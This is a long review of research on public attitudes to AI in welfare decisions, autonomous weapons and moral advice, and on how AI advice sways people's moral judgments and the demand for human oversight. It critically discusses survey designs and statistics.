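Automated welfare systems, which can speed up payments, have made such accusations and have also wrongly denied people benefits. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) asked 3,249 people in the US and UK how they would weigh speed against wrongful denials, and compared benefit recipients with non-recipients.

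In the first study, from February 2022, 987 Americans considered 36 combinations of speed and error. The AI was between one and six weeks faster than public servants, who took eight weeks, and it wrongly rejected between 5% and 30% more claims. People showed their preference for each combination on a slider from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, an extra week of speed made up for 2.4 percentage points of extra false rejections. In a UK study of 1,462 people that September, an extra week made up for about 5 points.

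Within these averages, claimants were less willing than others to let the AI decide, by 5.9 points on the slider in the US and 5.7 in the UK. In a conjoint experiment in December 2024, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as other people did, even though they are the ones who have to wait for the money. The two groups gave accuracy similar weight.

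The result complicates Bonnefon and colleagues' suggestion that people who fear biased human decisions are the least averse to machines. Claimants have reason to fear officials, but they may also have heard more than other people about automated systems that treat claimants as suspects. These studies also never offered claimants an AI that made fewer mistakes than public servants, so they don't show how claimants would respond to one. In the UK study, people slightly preferred a public servant (an average of 45.4) when the AI was equally fast and accurate.

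The UK study also tested a common safeguard by telling some participants that claimants could appeal to a human if they thought the AI had rejected them unfairly. Participants believed this, but it made no detectable difference to their preferences. In the court experiments, by contrast, even a brief human review closed the fairness gap. People may care more about whether a human is involved before the decision than whether a human hears appeals afterwards, when the claimant has already lost the money and has to fight to get it back.

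When non-claimants tried to answer as a claimant would, they overestimated claimants' acceptance of AI by 6.4 points in the US and 4.2 in the UK, even though the UK participants could earn a small bonus for accurate guesses. UK claimants, by contrast, predicted non-claimants' answers almost exactly. Non-claimants who had received other benefits in the past, or who knew a current claimant, were no more accurate than other non-claimants.

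## Do people accept weapons that choose their own targets?

An autonomous weapon, once launched, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Israel's Harpy, for example, searches for enemy radar signals and dives onto their source, and once it has found a match, the people who launched it can no longer stop it. With a remote-controlled drone, software may handle the flying and landing, but a human decides what to hit. When Bigman and Gray's participants read about a computer that made this decision itself, they gave it some of the lowest ratings in the series. Political scientists have asked much larger groups similar questions, partly because the answers may matter in law.

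The Martens Clause, part of the laws of war since 1899 and restated in the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, covers weapons that treaties don't mention. It prohibits methods of warfare contrary to the "dictates of public conscience". Interpretations of the clause differ, and public opinion is at most one part of public conscience. But Human Rights Watch cited the clause when it called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2012, which made it important to know whether the public objected to them.

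In May 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter used a YouGov survey to ask 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. According to *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), 55% opposed the weapons, including 39% who did so strongly, and nearly 20% weren't sure. Critics had accused campaigners of scaring people with the phrase "killer robots", so Carpenter used it for some participants and "fully autonomous weapons" for others. The wording made no significant difference. Opponents worried about malfunctions, machines' lack of a conscience, harm to civilians and use by dictators. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops. Few of them mentioned foreign civilians, according to Good Authority, a political science website.

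Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, asked whether this opposition depends on what people think the weapons are for. In his 2016 study, some people read a scenario before giving their opinion. Among those who read none, 48% opposed autonomous weapons and 38% supported them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, gives what appear to be the results for the others. Support was 61% when the weapons protected US soldiers and worked better than the alternatives, and 41% when they were for attack and worked no better. It also rose when other countries or armed groups were developing such weapons. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition put autonomous weapons in breach of the Martens Clause.

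Carpenter replied on the blog Duck of Minerva that the scenarios were biased in favor of the weapons. Some participants read that the weapons would protect troops, but none read that the weapons would malfunction or slaughter civilians. Carpenter also argued that conscience holds people back when breaking a rule looks useful. Polls can lead some Americans to support torture by describing cases in which it works, but that doesn't make torture morally acceptable to the public.

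In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) answered that he had claimed only to test whether context changes people's views, not to measure the public conscience. Most people know little about these weapons, so what politicians and campaigners tell them will shape their opinions. A question asked without context also can't separate dislike of autonomy from dislike of weapons. Horowitz had left out scenarios in which the weapons performed worse because Carpenter had already found opposition without using such scenarios. In a comment below Horowitz's reply, Carpenter wrote that the experiment had asked people to "turn their consciences off long enough to answer your survey questions".

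Carpenter was right that the experiment couldn't show how far support would fall after bad news. But Carpenter also wrote that 50% stayed strongly opposed after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. That can't be true of the most favourable scenario if 61% supported them there. Moral objections can also depend on results. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons because they might kill more civilians would have the same reason to prefer them if they killed fewer. Horowitz's scenarios were about troops, effectiveness and rival arsenals, so they didn't test this possibility.

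### Mistakes, blame and dignity

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) tested this in *Algorithmic Aversion*. In June 2022, 999 Americans read about a UN-mandated force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. The force has learned of a suspected training camp in a village. Its commander can send a drone whose human pilot chooses the target or a drone whose computer program chooses it. Either might mistake civilians for insurgents. Participants said which drone they preferred.

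Some participants learned nothing about how often each drone made this mistake, and only 7% of them chose the autonomous one. Others read that the risk was equal, or that it was somewhat or much higher for the piloted drone. The researchers report the differences between these groups as odds ratios. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone are the share who chose it divided by the share who didn't. For the group that learned nothing about the risk, that is 0.07 ÷ 0.93, or about 0.075. Multiplying by each odds ratio in turn and converting the resulting odds back to shares gives the approximate figures in the last column.

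| Risk of hitting civilians | Odds compared with the row above | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | | 7% |
| Equal | × 2.0 | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | × 10.2 | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | × 1.2 | about 66% |

Most people chose the machine once they knew it made fewer mistakes, much as they had chosen HealthComp over Dr. Jones. A modest advantage was enough, and the last increase in the table could be due to chance. But about a third still chose the piloted drone when it was much more likely to hit civilians. Perhaps they didn't believe the figures, or would not let a program choose whom to kill even if that put more civilians at risk. The shares also include people who opposed the strike altogether, because anyone who answered "neither" then had to pick a drone.

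People seem to assume that the program will make more mistakes unless they hear otherwise. Another 300 Americans, who read the version without risk figures, put the risk of misidentifying targets at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. The expected mistakes can't be the whole objection, though, because most people who read that the risks were equal still wanted the pilot.

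Critics of autonomous weapons also warn of a responsibility gap, since it seems unfair to blame a commander for an attack nobody could foresee. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka told one group that the risks were equal and that military officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing, but this did not detectably increase support for the autonomous drone. In a separate survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to establish legal accountability for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, but they were no more likely than the others to reject it. In the main experiment, only 8 of the 216 people given no risk figures mentioned responsibility when they explained their choice in their own words.

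People may still care about accountability. The officers were accountable whichever drone the commander sent, so participants had no particular reason to switch on that account. Some may also have doubted that a court would convict anyone.

A third objection is that a program treats its victims as data points, which violates their dignity even if it never makes a mistake. A month after the experiment, 836 of the participants answered three questions about dignity. Those more concerned about dignity had been less likely to choose the autonomous drone, except among people who had read that this drone was safer. The link may partly reflect the wording of the questions, since one of them was whether "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans", which is nearly the same as asking about autonomous weapons. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between death by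 one drone and death by the other, although 41% considered killing by the program less ethical.

The risk of error was the only factor that clearly changed people's choices, but opponents of autonomous weapons give other reasons more often. In a 2020 Ipsos poll that the researchers cite, 66% of opponents said that such weapons cross a moral line, 53% that they would be unaccountable, and 42% that they might malfunction. People may choose the reasons that sound most serious, or the risk figures may have persuaded those who cared about errors without changing the others' minds.

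The Boko Haram scenario could have inflated support, because people may be less particular about how an army kills terrorists. In *Mind over Metal* (2026), Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues therefore varied the enemy in an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, reports that it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, though Chinese participants were more supportive overall.

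### Six military uses in nine countries

Armies also use AI for much besides choosing targets. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, report a survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries, which Ipsos ran between January and March 2026. Participants rated how appropriate they found six uses, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Three of the uses involve lethal force and three don't, and within each set the researchers meant each use to leave more to the machine than the one before. These were the average ratings:

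| | Find enemy supply routes | Recommend evacuation routes | Control drones that jam communications | Identify air strike targets | Suggest attacks during combat | Destroy enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
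| Italy | 5.19 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| United States | 5.22 | 5.15 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |

The fully autonomous lethal system scored lowest in every country, but it fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom. The gap between AI that suggests attacks and AI that carries them out alone ranged from 0.22 points in Taiwan to 0.65 in Germany. People distinguished much less between AI that recommends safe evacuation routes and AI that identifies targets for air strikes. The targeting AI scored at most 0.30 points lower, and in Spain and Taiwan it scored slightly higher.

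These ratings look far more favourable than earlier poll results. In December 2018, 61% of people in 26 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 22% supported them, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Attitudes may have softened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but the questions differed too much to tell. Ipsos asked about weapons that select and attack targets in war, whereas Jungherr and colleagues described a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units", which sounds more like protection and could make respondents think of empty tanks.

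Many participants also gave no rating. In France, only 674 of the 1,000 participants rated the autonomous system. Across the nine countries, people with a stronger principled objection to lethal autonomy were more likely to leave all six uses unrated, so the averages probably overstate support somewhat.

The same participants agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Average agreement was 6.17 out of 7 in Germany and 5.49 in China, but the autonomous system still scored 4.15 in Germany and 4.98 in China. If their answers are taken literally, many of these people accepted a weapon that violates the principle they endorsed. They may not have been thinking of enemy soldiers' lives, or they may have agreed with a principle that sounds right without wanting their own army to be bound by it.

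Jungherr and colleagues then examined which attitudes go with support for military AI. The best predictor was the belief that AI benefits society. With the other attitudes held constant, people one standard deviation above average on this belief rated the six uses 0.63 points higher. For hawkish views on military force, the figure was 0.23 points. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy lowered ratings of the six uses by 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. It did matter for the autonomous lethal system, where it lowered ratings by 0.17 points, but still much less than the belief in AI's benefits.

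The researchers conclude that unease about killer robots doesn't extend to military AI in general. The averages in the table fit this conclusion, but another result is a reason for some caution about the exact figures. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest that people who think AI is dangerous may want their own army to have it before an enemy does. A simpler explanation is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question. This would make support appear to rise with every attitude in the survey and could hide part of the effect of principled opposition.

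### Opponents who could change their minds

Someone who says a machine should never decide who dies may be stating an absolute rule or expressing a fear about what would happen. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed*, separate these by asking whether a person's view is a moral conviction, and whether it concerns the nature of the weapons or their results. Together, the two questions give four kinds of reasoning. For example, a person convinced that killing by machine is wrong in itself should not be swayed by how accurate the weapons are. Another person, just as firmly convinced that armies must spare civilians, would have to switch to supporting autonomous weapons if they spared more civilians.

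Horowitz and Maxey tested this framework with two large US election surveys. Moral conviction was common, but opponents had different reasons. Some people's views depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. Carpenter and Horowitz may therefore each have been right about some of the opponents. A moral conviction about civilians is a matter of conscience too, and it can still lead people to support the weapons.

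In the survey reported in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013), 73% of active-duty personnel opposed these weapons, even though the weapons could keep them out of danger. Carpenter found this interesting because some critics of the campaign for a ban had said that only the military should make such decisions. The 73% figure is uncertain, because active-duty troops are well under 1% of American adults and a sample of 1,000 probably included only a handful. Veterans are a larger group, and 63% of them were opposed, not much more than the 55% of the whole sample.

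Soldiers have practical reasons to distrust autonomous weapons. The Patriot missile defence system, which is highly automated, has mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. Officers may also object for reasons that a general survey would miss, such as having to answer for an attack they did not choose.

### Who is in control?

Support for AI that only suggests attacks may depend on the human control people imagine. Jungherr and colleagues class this use as having a human in the loop, but the description participants read didn't mention anyone approving the attacks. Some participants may have pictured an officer carefully checking each suggestion.

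But an officer who approves every attack could still lack meaningful human control because they have too little time or understanding. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that a human on the loop becomes a rubber stamp in real combat, because machines act faster than people can think and people tend to defer to them. The organisation campaigns on AI policy, so it isn't neutral, but the more targets a system proposes per hour, the less time anyone has to examine each one. In the 2026 air strikes on Iran, AI reportedly helped US forces select an unprecedented number of targets in a short time.

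The US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, also clashed over limits on autonomous weapons in 2026. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic challenged in court. Jungherr and colleagues' survey ended on 2 March, too early to show which side Americans took. Of the six uses, Americans were least willing to accept the fully autonomous one, but average acceptance was still slightly above the midpoint.

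Governments have not agreed on a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a UN resolution on these weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel voted against it and China abstained, according to Vision of Humanity, a peace research website. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (2026) reports that all four countries refused to sign a declaration on military AI at a later summit in Spain.

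The danger of mistakes is currently the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, but Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka warn that support for a ban on those grounds could collapse if the weapons became better than humans at telling civilians from fighters. They recommend that campaigners who appeal to the public conscience also argue that killing by machine is wrong in itself. This argument persuades fewer people but would still apply if the technology improved.

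## How far do people trust and follow moral advice from AI?

If people object mainly to machines having authority over life and death, they should object much less to a machine that only advises the person deciding. Most people who read about Jason's operation did want Dr. Jones to hear HealthComp's recommendation. But advice can still determine what happens. If Dr. Jones would have decided against operating but decides to operate after hearing the recommendation, Jason has the operation because of HealthComp, even though a human made the decision.

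Researchers have measured both what people say about AI advisers and how much the advice changes their moral judgments. People say they trust an AI adviser less than a human one, but the AI's advice often seems to change their judgments about as much as a human's does.

### The same advice from a human and an AI

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 people. In the first, 1,008 UK residents considered dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. In one dilemma, people are hiding from enemy soldiers in a cellar, and a crying baby will give them away unless someone smothers it. Participants said what they thought should happen and then read advice from either a human expert or an AI. Some of the advice was utilitarian, meaning it favored the choice with the best overall result. The rest said killing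 is wrong even if it has good consequences. The human and the AI gave the same justifications.

People trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it for other issues, and would blame someone more for following its advice. The difference in trust was modest (partial eta squared of about 0.04), and whether people agreed with the advice mattered much more.

The second study, with 1,030 people, also asked how surprising the advice was. Participants expected utilitarian advice more from the AI and rule-based advice more from the human, which supports Dietvorst and Bartels' claim that people think machines weigh only consequences. They also trusted utilitarian advisers less, whether the advice was to kill someone or to help many strangers instead of someone close. In the first study, people trusted utilitarian advisers less in cases like the crying baby. When the death was only a side effect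 of saving others, they trusted the utilitarian adviser more, but mainly because most of them agreed with the advice.

Expecting AI advisers to be utilitarian may not explain why people distrust them, because people also trusted the AI less when it said that killing was wrong. And once Myers and Everett accounted for agreement in the second study, recommending a killing reduced trust in the human adviser more than in the AI. People may see such advice as a sign of bad character in a human but simply expect it from an AI. Myers and Everett suggest that an AI could therefore be useful for raising options that a human would be reluctant to mention.

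Compared with people who agreed with a human, those who agreed with the AI were also less confident that they would agree with it again. They seem to have attributed the AI's good advice partly to luck. Someone who doesn't know how a system reaches its answers can't infer much from a single answer that looks right, so the participants' doubt isn't necessarily prejudice.

Distrust of AI moral advice extends beyond Britain. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) summarises a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human advisers more than AI. Their own judgments still tended to move towards the AI's advice.

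### Moral reasoning without a label

People may well prefer an AI's moral reasoning to a human's when they don't know that an AI wrote it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages. Each pair discussed whether an act was wrong, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and a student in an introductory philosophy course wrote the other. The researchers chose the best answers from 68 students but used GPT-4's first answer each time.

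Participants first compared the ten pairs of passages without knowing that an AI was involved. On average, they rated GPT-4's passage as more intelligent in about three more pairs than they did the student's. GPT-4's lead was about two pairs for agreement, one and a half for trustworthiness, and one for virtue. There was no difference in compassion. Only seven participants guessed then that a machine had written some of the passages.

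The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair. They had expected participants to do no better than chance at identifying it, but participants were right 71% of the time on average. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's better answers may have helped participants identify it. There were also simpler clues. About 70% of participants mentioned word choice, and about as many mentioned length. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students', and the extra length could also have made GPT-4 seem more intelligent. Although participants had preferred GPT-4's reasoning, they rated their willingness to ask an AI for moral advice at an average of only 2.38 out of 5.

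GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, and later research has compared AI with a moral expert instead of first-year students. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) found that people rated a language model's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than the expert's, according to *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026). The expert was apparently Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the New York Times. *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes what seems to be an earlier version of the same research, in which people found AI answers more trustworthy, reliable and nuanced than Appiah's.

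None of this shows that the AI's moral judgments are correct. Raters have no answer key, so they can only go by how reasonable an answer sounds and whether they already agree with it. In the robbery example, GPT-4 and the student both said that the robber had acted wrongly, so participants could only judge which explanation was better.

A model's answers can also each sound reasonable but be inconsistent with one another. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that language models favour inaction in moral dilemmas and tend to answer "no" more often than "yes". Suppose one person asks a model whether to tell a friend about a partner's affair, and another asks whether to keep quiet in the same situation. If the model says no to both, at least one answer is wrong, but each person sees only one well-argued reply.

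### Does the advice change people's judgments?

Landes and colleagues tested this with everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds that they could get $300 online. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one piece of advice to keep the promise and another to take the extra money. Some of the 189 participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy.

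Participants rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100), but whether advice was labelled as coming from Shields or ChatGPT made no detectable difference to their judgments. Under both labels combined, judgments were about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale after selfish advice than after altruistic advice. Landes and colleagues conclude that the two advisers were equally persuasive, but the study was too small to establish that. The comparison had a standard error of about 5.5 points, so one adviser could have moved people ten points more than the other. Wolff's doctoral dissertation gives the conclusion some support, having found no meaningful difference between human and AI advisers in any of its four studies.

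The second experiment is more informative because it made people's opinions of the adviser differ much more. Its 490 participants chatted with AdviceAI, a model the researchers had instructed to give either useful or useless advice. When someone asked the useless version about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. People rated the quality of the useless version's advice at −33 and the useful version's at 38, on a scale from −50 to 50.

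The useful and useless versions of AdviceAI then gave the same sensible-sounding advice about the laptop or a similar dilemma. Selfish and altruistic advice moved people's judgments about 24 points apart when AdviceAI had been useful and about 29 points apart when it had been useless, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People said they were less willing to follow the useless version, but its bad record did not detectably reduce its influence.

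### Do the AI's reasons matter?

People might have ignored AdviceAI's record because they judged its arguments on their merits, a sensible way to treat an unreliable adviser. A third experiment, with 663 people, tested this by having AdviceAI recommend the selfish option with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. The advice without reasons restated the dilemma at similar length. The absurd reasons were that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

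Giving good reasons for a recommendation changed people's judgments no more than giving none, although people who read the good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink. Absurd reasons moved judgments about 7 points away from the recommendation. Landes and colleagues infer that people follow a recommendation if it "seems good enough", without weighing the argument for it. This may be too harsh on the participants, since people already know why $300 is better than $200 and the good reasons may have added little.

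Reasons mattered much more in an experiment in Moscow. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's classic studies, in which people often went along with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer. The 165 participants faced 18 dilemmas about matters such as sacrificing one person to save several. Some answered without outside influence. Others joined a video call with six actors and answered after four of them had given the same scripted answer. The rest heard a robotic voice, which they believed was an autonomous AI, give either a bare answer or one with a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. In 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what the researchers considered the usual moral view.

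On the study's index, a lower score is supposed to mean more conformity. The group pressured by human actors averaged 1.12, the group that heard the AI's reasons averaged 1.23, and the group that heard only its answers averaged 1.56. In this sample, the AI with reasons was about as influential as the actors. But each group had only about 41 people, so the true difference between the actors and the AI with reasons could be nearly as large as the difference between the actors and the AI without reasons.

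It is also unclear what the index measures. The paper first describes conformity as the share of answers that matched the script, but then calculates it from how close people's answers were to those of the group that had no outside influence. The researchers wrote the script to oppose that group's answers, so answering like that group should mean resisting the influence. The result needs a clearer replication before anyone relies on it.

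In the video call, 56% of participants' spoken answers differed from the ones they wrote privately, compared with only 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons. Venerina and colleagues take this as evidence that the AI's reasons really changed people's minds. However, the figure was even lower (0.8%) for the AI that gave no reasons, which they say had little influence. The low figures for both AIs may instead mean that people don't mind contradicting a machine out loud.

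The two studies may have found different results about reasons because the AI recommended different kinds of things. Many people would consider selling the laptop for more money anyway. An AI that recommends something most people consider wrong may look faulty unless it gives reasons, and some of the Moscow participants who heard no reasons said the AI needed more training. The Moscow study also didn't keep the messages the same length, so participants who heard reasons heard more from the AI.

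### When the AI argues back

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, had ChatGPT argue against moral judgments that people had already made. The participants were 56 adults aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83, all in Japan. They judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person (the switch version) or pushes a man off a footbridge to stop it (the footbridge version). They then read aloud a counterargument written from five perspectives and judged again.

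| | Reversed in the switch version | Reversed in the footbridge version |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 23% | 32% |
| Older adults | 39% | 41% |
| Everyone | 32% | 37% |

The difference in reversals between the age groups fell just short of statistical significance, though older adults' ratings shifted significantly more in the switch version. Age is also hard to separate from familiarity with language models, because 84% of the younger adults had used one before, compared with 12% of the older adults. In the footbridge version, the older adults who reversed their judgment scored lower on nearly all the cognitive tests than those who didn't.

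Trust in AI did not predict who would change their mind in either version. People were more likely to change their mind if they had found the judgment difficult and, in the switch version, if they had been less confident in it.

These percentages probably overstate how many people really changed their minds. The 6-point scale had no neutral answer, so moving from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted as a reversal. Some reversals might also have happened without ChatGPT, because no group read the same arguments from a human and no group answered twice without reading any arguments. The experiment also used only two dilemmas and did not check whether people kept their new opinions.

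### Two weeks later

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did retest its participants later. The study used two chatbots built from GPT-4o, one that argued from utilitarian principles and one that argued from moral rules. The 124 participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed all 20 with one of the chatbots and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them alone once more.

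In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act leads to a better overall result, and in the other half it doesn't. This lets researchers calculate separate scores for concern about results (U) and concern about rules against harm (D):

U = share of harmful acts rejected when they don't help − share rejected when they do

D = share rejected when they do help ÷ (1 − U)

For example, someone who rejects nine of the ten harmful acts that don't help and four of the ten that do has a U of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and a D of 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. A single count of rejected acts would mix the two concerns.

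Each chatbot raised participants' scores for the principle it argued from and left their scores for the other principle about the same. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by d = 0.90 on concern about rules and d = 0.98 on concern about results. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the chatbots' arguments. But participants saw the same dilemmas every time, so they may partly have remembered the answers they had settled on. Using different dilemmas in the last session would have been a better test of internalisation. Because nobody discussed the dilemmas with a human, the study doesn't show that a chatbot has more lasting influence than a friend or a philosophy teacher would.

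A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the discussions affected opinions on eleven new policies, such as compulsory organ donation and mandatory vaccination. The rule-based chatbot increased people's concern about rules, and people with more of this concern supported the policies less. A mediation analysis found this indirect effect on agreement with ten of the policies and on voting intentions for all eleven. It found no such effect for the utilitarian chatbot, perhaps because people who care about results can still disagree about what a policy will do. The link between moral outlook and policy views is only a correlation. People gave their policy views right after the discussions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effects last.

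### Can a sceptical person check the AI?

These experiments give hospitals and courts little reason to expect that officials who distrust AI will resist its bad moral judgments. People who had seen AdviceAI recommend potted plants followed its later advice as much as anyone else, and trust in AI did not predict who gave in to ChatGPT's counterarguments. People may not even notice that AI has influenced them. Venerina and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl in which people underestimated how much ChatGPT's advice had influenced them.

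People can distrust AI advisers and still be influenced by them, because someone who doubts an adviser in general may still find a particular piece of advice plausible. Similarly, the forecasters in Himmelstein and Budescu's study preferred certain advisers without giving their advice more weight. The difference in trust between human and AI advisers is also fairly small. If it reduced the AI's influence by a similarly small amount, most of these experiments would not have detected the reduction.

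Doubt about their own answer seems to make people change their minds. This is awkward for oversight because a second opinion matters most in difficult cases. An official reviewing an AI's recommendation about a kidney transplant would probably notice absurd reasons, but might well accept a wrong recommendation backed by ordinary ones, especially after struggling with the case.

Officials could record their own judgment before they see the AI's. The AI could still sway them, since Tamura and colleagues' participants had all committed to an answer and about a third reversed it. But the record would show how often the AI changes officials' minds, and in which direction. With only the final decisions, nobody could tell whether an official who always agrees with the AI reached the same conclusions independently.

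An experiment that uses the trolley problem can't show whether people changed their minds because of automation bias or because they learned something, since the problem has no agreed answer. Most participants kept their original judgment after reading ChatGPT's argument against it. But they were volunteers judging imaginary cases. An official who had to answer for a real patient's death might resist the AI more, or might be glad to share the responsibility with it.

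## How strong is the demand for a human in the loop, and where does it come from?

Most Americans want a human in the loop, even though an official who distrusts an AI can still end up following its advice. In a 2026 survey from Johns Hopkins University, more than 70% wanted a right to deal with a human in medical, legal, educational and government settings. That September, AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 US adults. About 8 in 10 called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans gave this answer about equally often.

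"Human control" can mean different things. A truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed for its report on the poll brought up *The Terminator*, a film about killer robots. Someone with that fear might not care whether an official checks each parole decision.

Survey questions about particular decisions are more informative. In July 2026, researchers led by Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 US adults about AI in hiring, loans, college admissions, parole and priority for medical procedures. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call on these decisions without human supervision. Some would let AI assist without making the final call, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted no AI involved at all.

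The most common answer therefore went further than asking for a human in the loop. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that people rate an official with an algorithm as fairer than an official alone, which seems to conflict with this answer, but their participants read that the official would still analyse every case. The Rutgers sample came from an online panel with quotas instead of random selection, so the exact shares are uncertain.

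People are more open to AI in health care when someone reviews its work. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. Respondents were most willing to accept AI for translating for patients and least willing to accept it for deciding insurance claims. For tasks like diagnosis and treatment, 60% were uncomfortable with AI and 30% were comfortable.

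People may still want a human involved even if AI performs better. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) asked 1,397 US adults in March 2026 to suppose that AI had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% preferred to rely on AI and a human together, 14% on a human alone and 3% on AI alone. A Quinnipiac professor involved in the poll took this as a sign of distrust. But the pollsters didn't say how accurate the two would be together, and many people may have assumed that two readers would miss less than one.

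Pollsters usually ask about oversight without mentioning its drawbacks. A human who checks every scan needs time and a salary, and may overrule the machine when it is right. The AP-NORC poll also didn't ask people to trade one goal against another. Most gave high priority to both human control and economic growth, and about half did so for technological innovation.

A Quinnipiac question in September 2026 did mention a drawback. In the second poll called *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". However, slower development was hardly a drawback for most of these people. When they chose between options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

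### What people would give up for a human

Conjoint experiments better measure how much people would give up to have a human involved, because people have to choose between imperfect systems. In Horvath, James and colleagues' *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (2023), 2,143 UK residents chose between pairs of systems for granting permits. The survey took place in December 2019, well before chatbots became widespread. Everyone judged systems for work visas. Half then judged systems for residential parking permits based on location, which left officials little discretion, and the other half judged systems for parking permits based on need and caring responsibilities, which left officials a lot.

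In every system, an algorithm made 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the decision and an official made the rest. The systems also varied in the algorithm's accuracy (80%, 90% or 99%), the cost of each application, whether applicants could appeal, and other features.

For visas, people were 4 percentage points more likely to choose a system if the official made 75% of the decision instead of none of it. Raising the algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 99% made them 18 points more likely to choose it. Raising the cost per application from £10 to £100 made them 8 points less likely to, about twice the effect of involving the official.

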